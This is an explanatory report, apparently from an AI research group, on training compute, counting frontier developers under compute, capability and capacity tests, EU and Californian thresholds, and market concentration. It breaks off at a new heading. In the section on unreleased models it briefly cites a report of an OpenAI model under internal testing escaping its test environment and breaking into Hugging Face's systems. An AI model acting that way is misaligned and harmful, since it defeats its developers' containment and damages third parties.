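# How many organisations train frontier AI models, and what open models, tools and forks change

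## What it takes to train a large model and what can be shared

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, usually one that reads and writes text, trained at or near the highest level of computing power or capability of its time. Training one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and few organisations have access to that many. This has led to a dispute about who controls the technology. Some observers think a handful of companies control something the rest of the economy will have to rent. Others respond that models of similar ability can be downloaded for free a few months later, and that nobody can recall a file once people have copied it.

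*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimated the computing capacity of five leading developers at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the most, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip), and SpaceXAI had the least, equivalent to about 600,000. Yet the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Whether these two findings conflict depends on what a downloaded model contains, which in turn depends on how developers make it.

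### How a model is made

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The function has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine what it computes. Training sets the parameters, and their final values are the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly small amount of code can run the model.

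Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, is a convenient example because Meta described it in unusual detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model is now old, and its training run was small compared with the largest recent ones.

Meta's team began by training many small models, of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on budgets of between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). At each budget they tried several sizes to see which did best. The ideal amount of training text grew roughly with the square root of the budget. They then extended the curve to a budget almost four thousand times larger than their biggest experiment, which predicted an ideal size of 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. They also used small models to choose the mixture of training text, training them on a candidate mixture and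 predicting how a large model would do. About half of the final mixture was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, and the rest was code and text in many languages. Each of these experiments takes far less compute than the main run, but they require people who can tell what is worth trying.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text while an algorithm adjusts its parameters to improve the predictions. The text needs a lot of preparation. Meta's team removed duplicate pages and documents, lines that recurred too often, and sites full of personal information. They also trained classifiers to pick out the better pages. Llama 2, the previous model, helped build its successor by making judgements that some of those classifiers learned from.

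Pretraining also occupies the most chips at one time. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s, plus 7,500 servers for storage. No single chip can hold a model of this size, so engineers split the model and its data across thousands of chips and synchronise their work. Even with careful tuning, the chips reached only 38 to 43 percent of their theoretical speed. Hardware failures also interrupted training. Meta attributed 148 interruptions to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' memory.

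A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, which post-training corrects. Post-training includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, such as requests paired with good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Meta's team kept to simpler methods because they found complex reinforcement learning less stable and harder to scale. Other developers have since relied heavily on post-training, and the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, says that capability improvements increasingly come from this stage. The data is largely created for the purpose: written examples, human preferences between two answers, and problems whose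 solutions a program can check. Reinforcement learning also needs many chips, because the model has to produce all the attempts before they can be scored.

Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Businesses mostly reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to a hosted model and receive replies. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how sellers charge for this by the token. The model reads a prompt in a single pass but writes its answer one token at a time, so tokens written cost more than tokens read. Inference needs no new training data, but its cost recurs with every use. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity for inference and half for research and training.

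The prospectuses of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which Epoch AI reviewed, give some idea of how computing and staff costs compare. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $183 million on computing for research and development (R&D), $72 million on staff and $9 million on inference. Over the first three quarters, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D computing, $48 million on staff and $38 million on inference. Both companies therefore spent two to three times as much on R&D computing alone as on staff. Spending is far higher at the top of the industry. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023.

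### Measuring a training run

The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into it. For language models a rule of thumb comes close enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

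6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

and this is the figure Meta reports.

Each of Meta's chips performed about 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that rate, 16,384 of them running without a break would take about 67 days, or 26 million chip-hours, to complete the training run. Epoch AI uses a 2024 rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for an H100, so renting the chips for the run would have cost about $40 million to $80 million.

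The rule also shows why running a model takes much less compute than training it. Only the two operations of the forward pass remain, so Llama 3.1 405B would have to process some 47 trillion tokens for its users before that work required as much arithmetic as its pretraining. A popular model can reach that total. OpenRouter, a single marketplace for model access, carried over 100 trillion tokens in 2025 across all the models it lists, according to Demirer and colleagues.

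Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on any given token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, follows the usual practice of counting only these active parameters in the formula, so a headline parameter count can make a run look bigger than it was. The number of training tokens can also mislead. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, but it took less than a twentieth of the compute because it has only 8 billion parameters. The formula also leaves out the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, and this omission is growing.

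Outsiders often lack the figures needed to calculate the training compute of closed models. Epoch AI has estimated it for some of them from their benchmark scores. When tested on models of known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of was for Grok 4, by Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, thirteen times the Llama figure. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

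### The experiments behind a finished model

The calculations above cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Developers also pay for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI divided their spending between final runs and this other work. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Both publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the operations in each final run, convert them into chip-hours and multiply by a rental price. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

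| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These numbers are rough. The OpenAI estimate rests on documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter, and on Epoch AI's guess about how the company spread its research costs over several years. About 40 percent of MiniMax's total for final runs comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Denain and Wu also note that they measured dollars, not operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the gap in operations is probably narrower. Still, final runs would make up even half of the spending only if their estimated share were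 too low by a factor of two at MiniMax and five at OpenAI. The finding seems to hold for these three companies, though it may not for every developer.

In a much smaller project, the final run took more computing than the experiments. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, trained a 3-billion-parameter model called SmolLM3 and wrote up the work. Experiments and debugging took over 160,000 chip-hours, a little more than half as many as the final run, according to the summary *What training a world-class LLM looks like*. A team building a small model with methods that others have already tested has less to find out through experiments.

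The split matters because a published model's weights don't show the failed experiments behind them, including which other data mixtures the team tried and what went wrong at larger scale. Published papers only partly fill this gap. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) criticises such reports for showing what worked and leaving out the bugs and the debugging.

Denain and Wu argue that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer from the leaders can match the result for a fraction of what it cost them. This predicts that companies behind the frontier will spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to settle it. Any saving would apply only to reaching a point someone else has already reached. A developer who wants to go further has to pay for new experiments, and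 downloaded weights do little to reduce that cost.

### From chip to application

Few model makers own the machines they depend on. Nvidia, AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon are the main designers of AI chips, and most of the chips go to a few very large buyers. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent it from cloud companies. Developers can also rent from a rival. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes Anthropic's agreement to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built for its own models. The same analysis found that the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025,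 which leaves plenty of chips for other people to run models on.

Customers often get access to a model through an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own or rented chips and sells the output. The maker of a closed model decides who may serve it, while anyone with suitable chips can serve an open-weight model, subject to the licence. Demirer and colleagues found more than twenty providers selling access to some open-weight models. Aggregators such as OpenRouter offer many models through one API, pass each request to a provider according to price or speed, and take a fee of about 5 percent. People then use the models through applications such as coding assistants or customer-service systems. Some firms fill several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing, trains the Gemini models and sells products built on them.

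### What a developer can hand over

Weights are the most useful thing a developer can release. The recipient can run the model without needing the developer's permission each time, and can fine-tune it for far less than it cost to pretrain. Running a large model still requires a lot of memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in one of Meta's eight-chip servers. Smaller models need less, and in 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

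Developers can also release their code, training data and methods, though they differ widely in how much they share. The data is easy to move. At about four characters per token, Llama's 15.6 trillion training tokens take up about 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard disks. Training code is harder to reuse. Meta's engineers tuned their scheduling software to the wiring of their own cluster and rewrote parts of Nvidia's communication library to suit it, so a team with different machines would have to redo some of that work. Methods can be shared in a paper. Other teams can start from the data mixture and scaling curves in Meta's paper without repeating the experiments that produced them.

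A chip in use for one developer's training run is unavailable to everybody else, whereas a thousand people can use copies of the same weights at once. Releasing weights does not relieve the chip shortage. Skilled staff can change employers, but the old employer then loses them. Experience can be shared in part. A developer could publish its records of failed runs, as Hugging Face partly did with its playbook. Much of the rest is judgement about which fault to suspect when a run goes wrong. Engineers learn this mainly by dealing with failures in large runs, which require chips.

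## Which organisations train frontier models

Few organisations can pay for large training runs, but the number of frontier developers depends on how the term is defined. A frontier developer may be an organisation that has used more than a certain amount of compute in one training run, one whose models score near the top on tests, or one with the most chips. These definitions include different companies. For example, Epoch AI (2026) wants its data on chip use to cover both the developers with the most compute and those that compete on capability with less, such as the leading Chinese labs. So far the data cover only five American companies, because Epoch AI's researchers know that part of the industry best.

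### Counting by training compute

Epoch AI keeps a list of models that took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, about a quarter of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Its researchers reviewed recent releases from seven companies known to have enough hardware. They also searched public leaderboards, including two devoted to Chinese models, for models that scored as well as the weakest ones known to be near or above the threshold.

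When a developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens, the formula from the previous section gives a model's training compute. For many closed models, the researchers have to work backwards from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and read off the compute that matches the closed model's score. Their estimate is the median over all the benchmarks. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but some errors are much larger. In testing, its estimate for DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was 4.6 times the real compute.

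The curve converts capability into compute on the assumption that all developers need roughly the same compute to reach a given score, so it will tend to overestimate the compute used by efficient developers. For closed models, the compute test is therefore partly a capability test.

The list runs to mid-2025 and contains 33 models. Grouped by developer, they come from twelve organisations:

| Organisation | Models on the list | Largest estimate (FLOP) |
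|---|---|---|
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) |
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 (run unfinished) |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Z.ai | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |

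Seven of the twelve are American, three are Chinese, one is French and one is Saudi. Raising the threshold to 10^26 leaves only xAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic's place is doubtful because the plausible range for its Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest run leaves five organisations.

The evidence is also weakest for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which account for 19 of the 33 models. None of the nine estimates that Epoch AI's researchers call high-precision is for a model from these three companies. Eight models, all from OpenAI or Google, have no numerical estimate. The researchers included them because of their performance and the hardware their makers had. Another 22 models probably fall below the threshold, but the researchers could not confidently rule them out.

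Epoch AI's later figures, which run to December 2025, change these findings only slightly. They would add Alibaba as a thirteenth organisation, based on a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen3-Max. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5, still below 10^26, and has no estimate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The largest training run it knows of, for Grok 4, dates from July 2025 or earlier. Developers have probably trained larger models since then without publishing enough for anyone to estimate their size.

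### Why a fixed threshold captures more models every year

The number of models above any fixed compute threshold can only go up, and forecasters expect it to go up fast. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

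For the second forecast, the forecasters first project the largest training run of each year from spending on hardware, the price of computing and the length of the run. They then assume that other runs will be spread out below the largest one much as they have been since 2010. Finally, they project how many notable models will appear each year, draw that many training runs from the distribution and count those above the compute threshold. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, the annual number of notable models grows by 18 percent, and the count reaches 235. The count is 61 if investment stalls and only one or two developers keep spending at that level, and 528 if investors spend heavily and spread the money widely.

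These figures count only notable models that had their own training run. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The notability requirement excludes many models far below the frontier. At 10^23 FLOP, the forecasters knew of at least 324 models and classed 156 as notable.

In the same forecast, hundreds of models exceed the threshold, but in the median scenario only 11 models in 2030 come within a factor of ten of that year's largest training run. Some developers will presumably make more than one of those 11. The historical median is three such models a year.

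Some arithmetic shows how both can be true. In mid-2025, 10^26 FLOP was a fifth of the largest known run. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, in five years it will be about 2,000 times bigger, and 10^26 FLOP will be about one ten-thousandth of it. Meanwhile, a run of fixed size gets cheaper. At the chip speeds and rental prices used earlier for Llama 3.1, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $105 million to $210 million. Chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, and five more years at that rate would lower the cost to between $28 million and $57 million. Many more organisations can pay that. If they trained models above 10^26 FLOP, it would show that an old frontier had become affordable, but not whether anyone new had reached the current one.

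A relative definition avoids this problem. Epoch AI's main database calls a model "frontier" if its training compute was among the ten largest when it was released. In the mid-2025 list, the ten largest estimates belong to six organisations: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Z.ai. The missing estimates could not raise that number, because they are all for models from OpenAI and Google, which are already counted. But a top ten always has ten models, however hard they are to train, so it cannot show whether more organisations are becoming able to train them.

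### The thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly set fixed thresholds for training compute. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that, under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is presumed to be general-purpose, and one trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk". A provider must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the higher threshold. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach these duties. A smaller model can also be classified as a systemic risk under other criteria in an annex to the Act.

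The Act should eventually yield an official count, because Article 52, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. The AI Office's first formal requests for information, sent on August 24, 2026, give a rough idea of the number. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that they went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the Commission did not disclose the full list. That figure is higher than the number of frontier developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the AI Office put additional questions to providers of models with systemic risk, which implies that some recipients had no such model.

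California set its threshold ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), better known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. According to the National Law Review, it defines a "frontier developer" as any person who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The law places the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A state department must review the definitions annually, so the threshold may change.

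On the mid-2025 data, the European threshold would have applied to models from a dozen organisations, and the Californian threshold to models from xAI and perhaps Anthropic. The true Californian number is probably higher, because a company knows its own training compute and may well have duties under the law for a run that no outsider has been able to estimate.

### Counting by capability

As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Deciding which other organisations are near the frontier requires a scale and a cut-off. A common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

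The number of frontier developers depends heavily on how close to the top score a developer has to be. In Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, which are now a year old, Gemini 3 Pro led with 154 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 152 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 150. Grok 4 had 147, and Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 had about 145 each. Three developers were within five points of the top score, and at least seven were within ten, three of them Chinese. The order at the top was also unclear, since the uncertainty range for GPT-5.2 included the scores of both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

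Benchmarks may also rank models differently from real work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work and published the results as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. The two named models score about the same on the index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher when people graded the work by hand. Six models and one employer's tasks are a small sample, but a gap that large makes a five-point difference on the index a weak basis for deciding which organisations are at the frontier.

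A gap in months is easier to interpret than a gap in index points. Since 2023, every model that set a new high on the index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have reached the same level an average of seven months later, with a range of four to 14 months. China has had no frontier developer in this period if "frontier" means only the very best model, but it has had several if the definition allows a lag of half a year or so. The definition should depend on what the count is for. A seven-month lag matters a great deal to a company selling the best coding assistant, but much less to a government asking how many organisations could soon build a model with a given dangerous ability.

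### Counting by computing capacity

The capacity test asks how many chips a developer can use for research, training and inference together. These are Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
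| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The intervals are wide because only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time, and it reported electrical power rather than chips, with 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this power into chips using the mix of chips that Nvidia had been selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives 1.64 million, close to the figure in the table. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because it starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and a company might well skew an estimate of its rival's capacity.

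The table measures chip use, and a ranking by ownership would look quite different. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But about half of Google's capacity goes to its cloud business, and advertising and recommendation systems use part of the rest, which leaves Google DeepMind with about as much capacity as OpenAI. A developer that rents its chips, as OpenAI does, can grow very quickly if it has the money, but it relies on suppliers that may be competitors. SpaceXAI is instead renting out capacity. The data centre it agreed to rent to Anthropic holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, half of what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025.

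In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone had used 10 to 15 percent of the AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025. The finding that all five developers together used less than half depends on how many chips were running, which is uncertain. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. If that takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the medians in the table add up to 38 percent of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running, and the five developers used just over half. Either way, a lot of computing capacity lay outside these companies.

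That may not last. The May analysis includes a simple scenario in which two developers start with 20 percent of the world's capacity and quadruple their own every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

This gives 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five. The result depends heavily on the starting point. The same analysis put OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15 to 20 percent, and from 15 percent they would reach only 63 percent in five years. A falling share need not mean fewer chips. If the world's capacity triples every year, it grows 243-fold in five years, and everyone outside the top two would still end up with nearly 50 times their starting capacity. They would fall far behind the leaders but could train models much larger than any that exist today.

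Five years of such growth is implausible, as the analysis itself shows. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. Once two companies used most of the chips, they could grow only as fast as chip production did. To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year.

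The figures for 2026 so far are in line with the early part of the scenario. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that compute spending has been growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity, based on chip sales, grew 2.6-fold in a year. Spending is an imperfect guide to capacity, especially in a year when rental prices rose by about 30 percent. The ranking in the table has probably changed. Anthropic spent about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but by the third quarter it was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend for all of 2026.

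The capacity test is incomplete because nobody has made comparable estimates for the Chinese labs or for the internal efforts of Microsoft and Amazon. Having many chips also does not guarantee a leading model. Meta, for example, was fourth by capacity at the end of 2025 but was still spending heavily to catch up in May 2026.

### Cases on which the tests disagree

A company that only fine-tunes other developers' models would not appear on Epoch AI's list, which leaves out fine-tuned versions, and European rules will rarely treat it as the provider of a new model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission's guidelines suggest that the company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If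 the company cannot find out the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch.

The one-third limit seems too high to catch everything important. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and that R1, the reasoning model built on it, took 4.0 × 10^24 in total, so the additional training used about 18 percent as much compute as the original. An outside company doing the same work on V3's weights would have fallen well short of the limit, even though R1 was one of the most capable models of early 2025. California's SB 53 is stricter because it adds the compute used for retraining to the total, according to 虎嗅网.

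R1 also shows that an efficient lab can stay below the threshold and still match a model trained with far more compute. It scored 139.3 on the capabilities index. Grok 3, which xAI released four weeks later, scored 138.7 and took nearly 90 times as much compute to train (3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, in a later estimate than the one in the table). This is partly because R1 is a reasoning model, so it does a lot of computing when it answers, which training compute leaves out. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, another reasoning model, reached 145 later in 2025 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot is among the twelve organisations above 10^25. Leaving them out is correct when counting who can carry out the largest training runs, but it is a serious error for a regulator who uses compute to estimate capability. Among the rules described above, only the European annex of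 additional criteria offers a remedy.

Other organisations stay on the list after they stop training frontier models. Inflection trained two models at about 10^25 FLOP. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and the company turned to selling AI services to businesses. A count of every organisation that has ever passed a threshold will always include Inflection. The Californian definition also has no time limit, since it covers anyone who "has trained" a large enough model. Counting only recent training runs would be better, but that requires up-to-date compute estimates, which are missing for the latest closed models.

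Models that never leave the company are even harder to count. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios (November 2026) reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. No list of public models can include these, and no outside benchmark has scored them. They don't change the number of developers, since Anthropic and OpenAI already count under nearly every definition, but they do change the distance between those two companies and everyone else. The seven-month gap with China compares only released models, so the real gap is longer if American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do.

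The laws also cover unreleased models only partly. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. 虎嗅网 calls this a structural loophole and cites an incident in the summer of 2026, when a model that OpenAI was testing internally escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run. But according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators dropped the requirement to publish risk assessments of models used internally, and developers instead send confidential summaries to a state office. Of the three tests, only capacity counts unreleased models, because they use chips like any others, but it doesn't show how capable they are.

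## Whether the cost of training leaves room for only a few sellers

About a dozen organisations have trained very large models, but three of them receive most of what businesses spend on models. One explanation is that only a company with enormous sales can recover the cost of training. If so, the number of sellers will stay small even if many more organisations learn to build frontier models.

Economists call a market concentrated when a few firms make most of the sales. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

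HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four firms of equal size score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so if one of the four has 70 percent of sales and the others have 10 percent each, the index rises to 5,200. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about two in this example.

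### What businesses spend on each provider

Three companies account for 88 percent of American enterprises' use of models through APIs, according to *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), an annual report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. People who worry about concentration often quote this figure. A research firm surveyed 495 US decision-makers in November 2025 about the share of their AI work that ran on each model. Tully and colleagues weighted the answers by the scale of each enterprise's use and compared them with published financial results where they could. The 88 percent therefore estimates dollars spent, although Tully and colleagues call it usage. The three companies' share of tokens would probably be smaller, because many of the models in the other 12 percent are cheap open-weight ones.

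Menlo commissioned another survey in September 2026, with nearly 400 respondents. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the results, puts the same three companies' share at 95 percent. The table also includes Menlo's figures for 2023 and those from the *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Menlo Ventures, 2025).

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Others | HHI |
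|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 50% | 7% | 31% | 2,693 to 3,654 |
| Mid-2025 | 32% | 25% | 20% | 23% | 2,049 to 2,578 |
| Late 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | 12% | 2,770 to 2,914 |
| September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 5% | 4,067 to 4,092 |

The lower HHI figure is calculated as if the other sellers had negligible shares, and the higher one as if they were a single firm. The small changes may not reflect real changes in concentration, because the samples differ and Menlo has revised its totals between editions (it put enterprise spending for 2025 at $37 billion, then at $33 billion). The rise in 2026 is too large to dismiss, since it took the market from the equivalent of about three and a half equal firms to two and a half.

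The 2023 and late 2025 scores are similar, yet OpenAI's share almost halved between those dates and Anthropic's more than tripled. The index measures how unequal the shares are at one moment, so it gives the same score whether the leader is secure or about to lose its place.

Many of the people publishing these figures have a stake in them. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and the web page for its latest edition, Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), has a banner congratulating Anthropic on its stock market listing. The 88 percent figure also appears in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), which presents open-weight models as a remedy for concentration. Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote it, works for Reflection, which develops such models.

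Another investor's survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), put OpenAI first instead, with about 56 percent of large companies' spending on models. Wang, Kahl and Xu work for Andreessen Horowitz and disclose that it has invested in OpenAI. The results may also differ because of which companies each survey counted. Wang and colleagues questioned executives at 100 companies with at least $500 million in revenue and left out AI coding startups, which are heavy users of Anthropic's models, while Menlo's weighting included startups.

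The ranking also depends on the question asked. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reported on 162 enterprises that named their main platform for running AI agents in August 2026. Of these, 33 percent named OpenAI, 24 percent Google and 11 percent Anthropic. That survey counted each company once, however much it spent. A different company leads in each of the two investors' surveys, but in both the leader has more than half of the spending. A share of 56 percent alone adds 3,136 points to the index, so the market is highly concentrated according to either survey.

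### The argument for a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply at a lower total cost than several firms could. Water supply is the standard example, because a second network of pipes would add to the cost without supplying more water. Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (September 2023) that the market for the most capable AI models also tends towards natural monopoly.

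Developers of frontier models have high fixed costs. They have to pay for computing power, data and staff before they sell anything, and these costs are the same whether they then serve a thousand customers or a hundred million. The estimated cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 was over $100 million.

Their second premise is that each additional answer costs little to produce. Together, these two premises create economies of scale, meaning that the average cost falls as sales grow. Suppose n firms each spend F on training, share sales of Q million tokens equally, and pay c to process each million. Then

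average cost = n × F / Q + c

If training a model costs $1 billion, running it costs $1 per million tokens, and customers buy 10^15 tokens, a single firm has an average cost of $1 + $1 = $2 per million tokens. If ten firms each train a model and split the same sales equally, each has to recover its $1 billion from a tenth of the tokens, and the average cost rises to $10 + $1 = $11. A monopolist could charge $5, make a large profit and still undercut all ten. Economies of scope strengthen the effect, because the cost of training one general model can be spread across many lines of business, such as planning holidays and checking code.

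Vipra and Korinek also argue that early entrants have already secured scarce inputs (chips, proprietary data and experienced engineers), and a newcomer has to bid for what remains. Much of the talent works for the market leaders, so a rival must pay people enough to leave. Leaders had also begun to keep their methods secret. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-4's size and architecture.

Finally, a developer with market power could extend it into the market for products built on its models. It could bundle the model with office software, give favoured partners early access, cut off a customer that had become a competitor, or sell below cost until its rivals gave up. Vipra and Korinek saw early signs of several of these practices, including OpenAI letting selected companies build on GPT-4 before its release. They also saw a limit to this power, because a manufacturer or hospital holds specialised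 data that a model developer would find hard to replace.

Their conclusion applies only to the frontier. They expected intense competition among models behind it, which need fewer chips and less rare expertise. Even at the frontier, they thought a small group of sellers might emerge, and they wanted competition authorities to keep the market open to new sellers.

### How many developers the market can pay for

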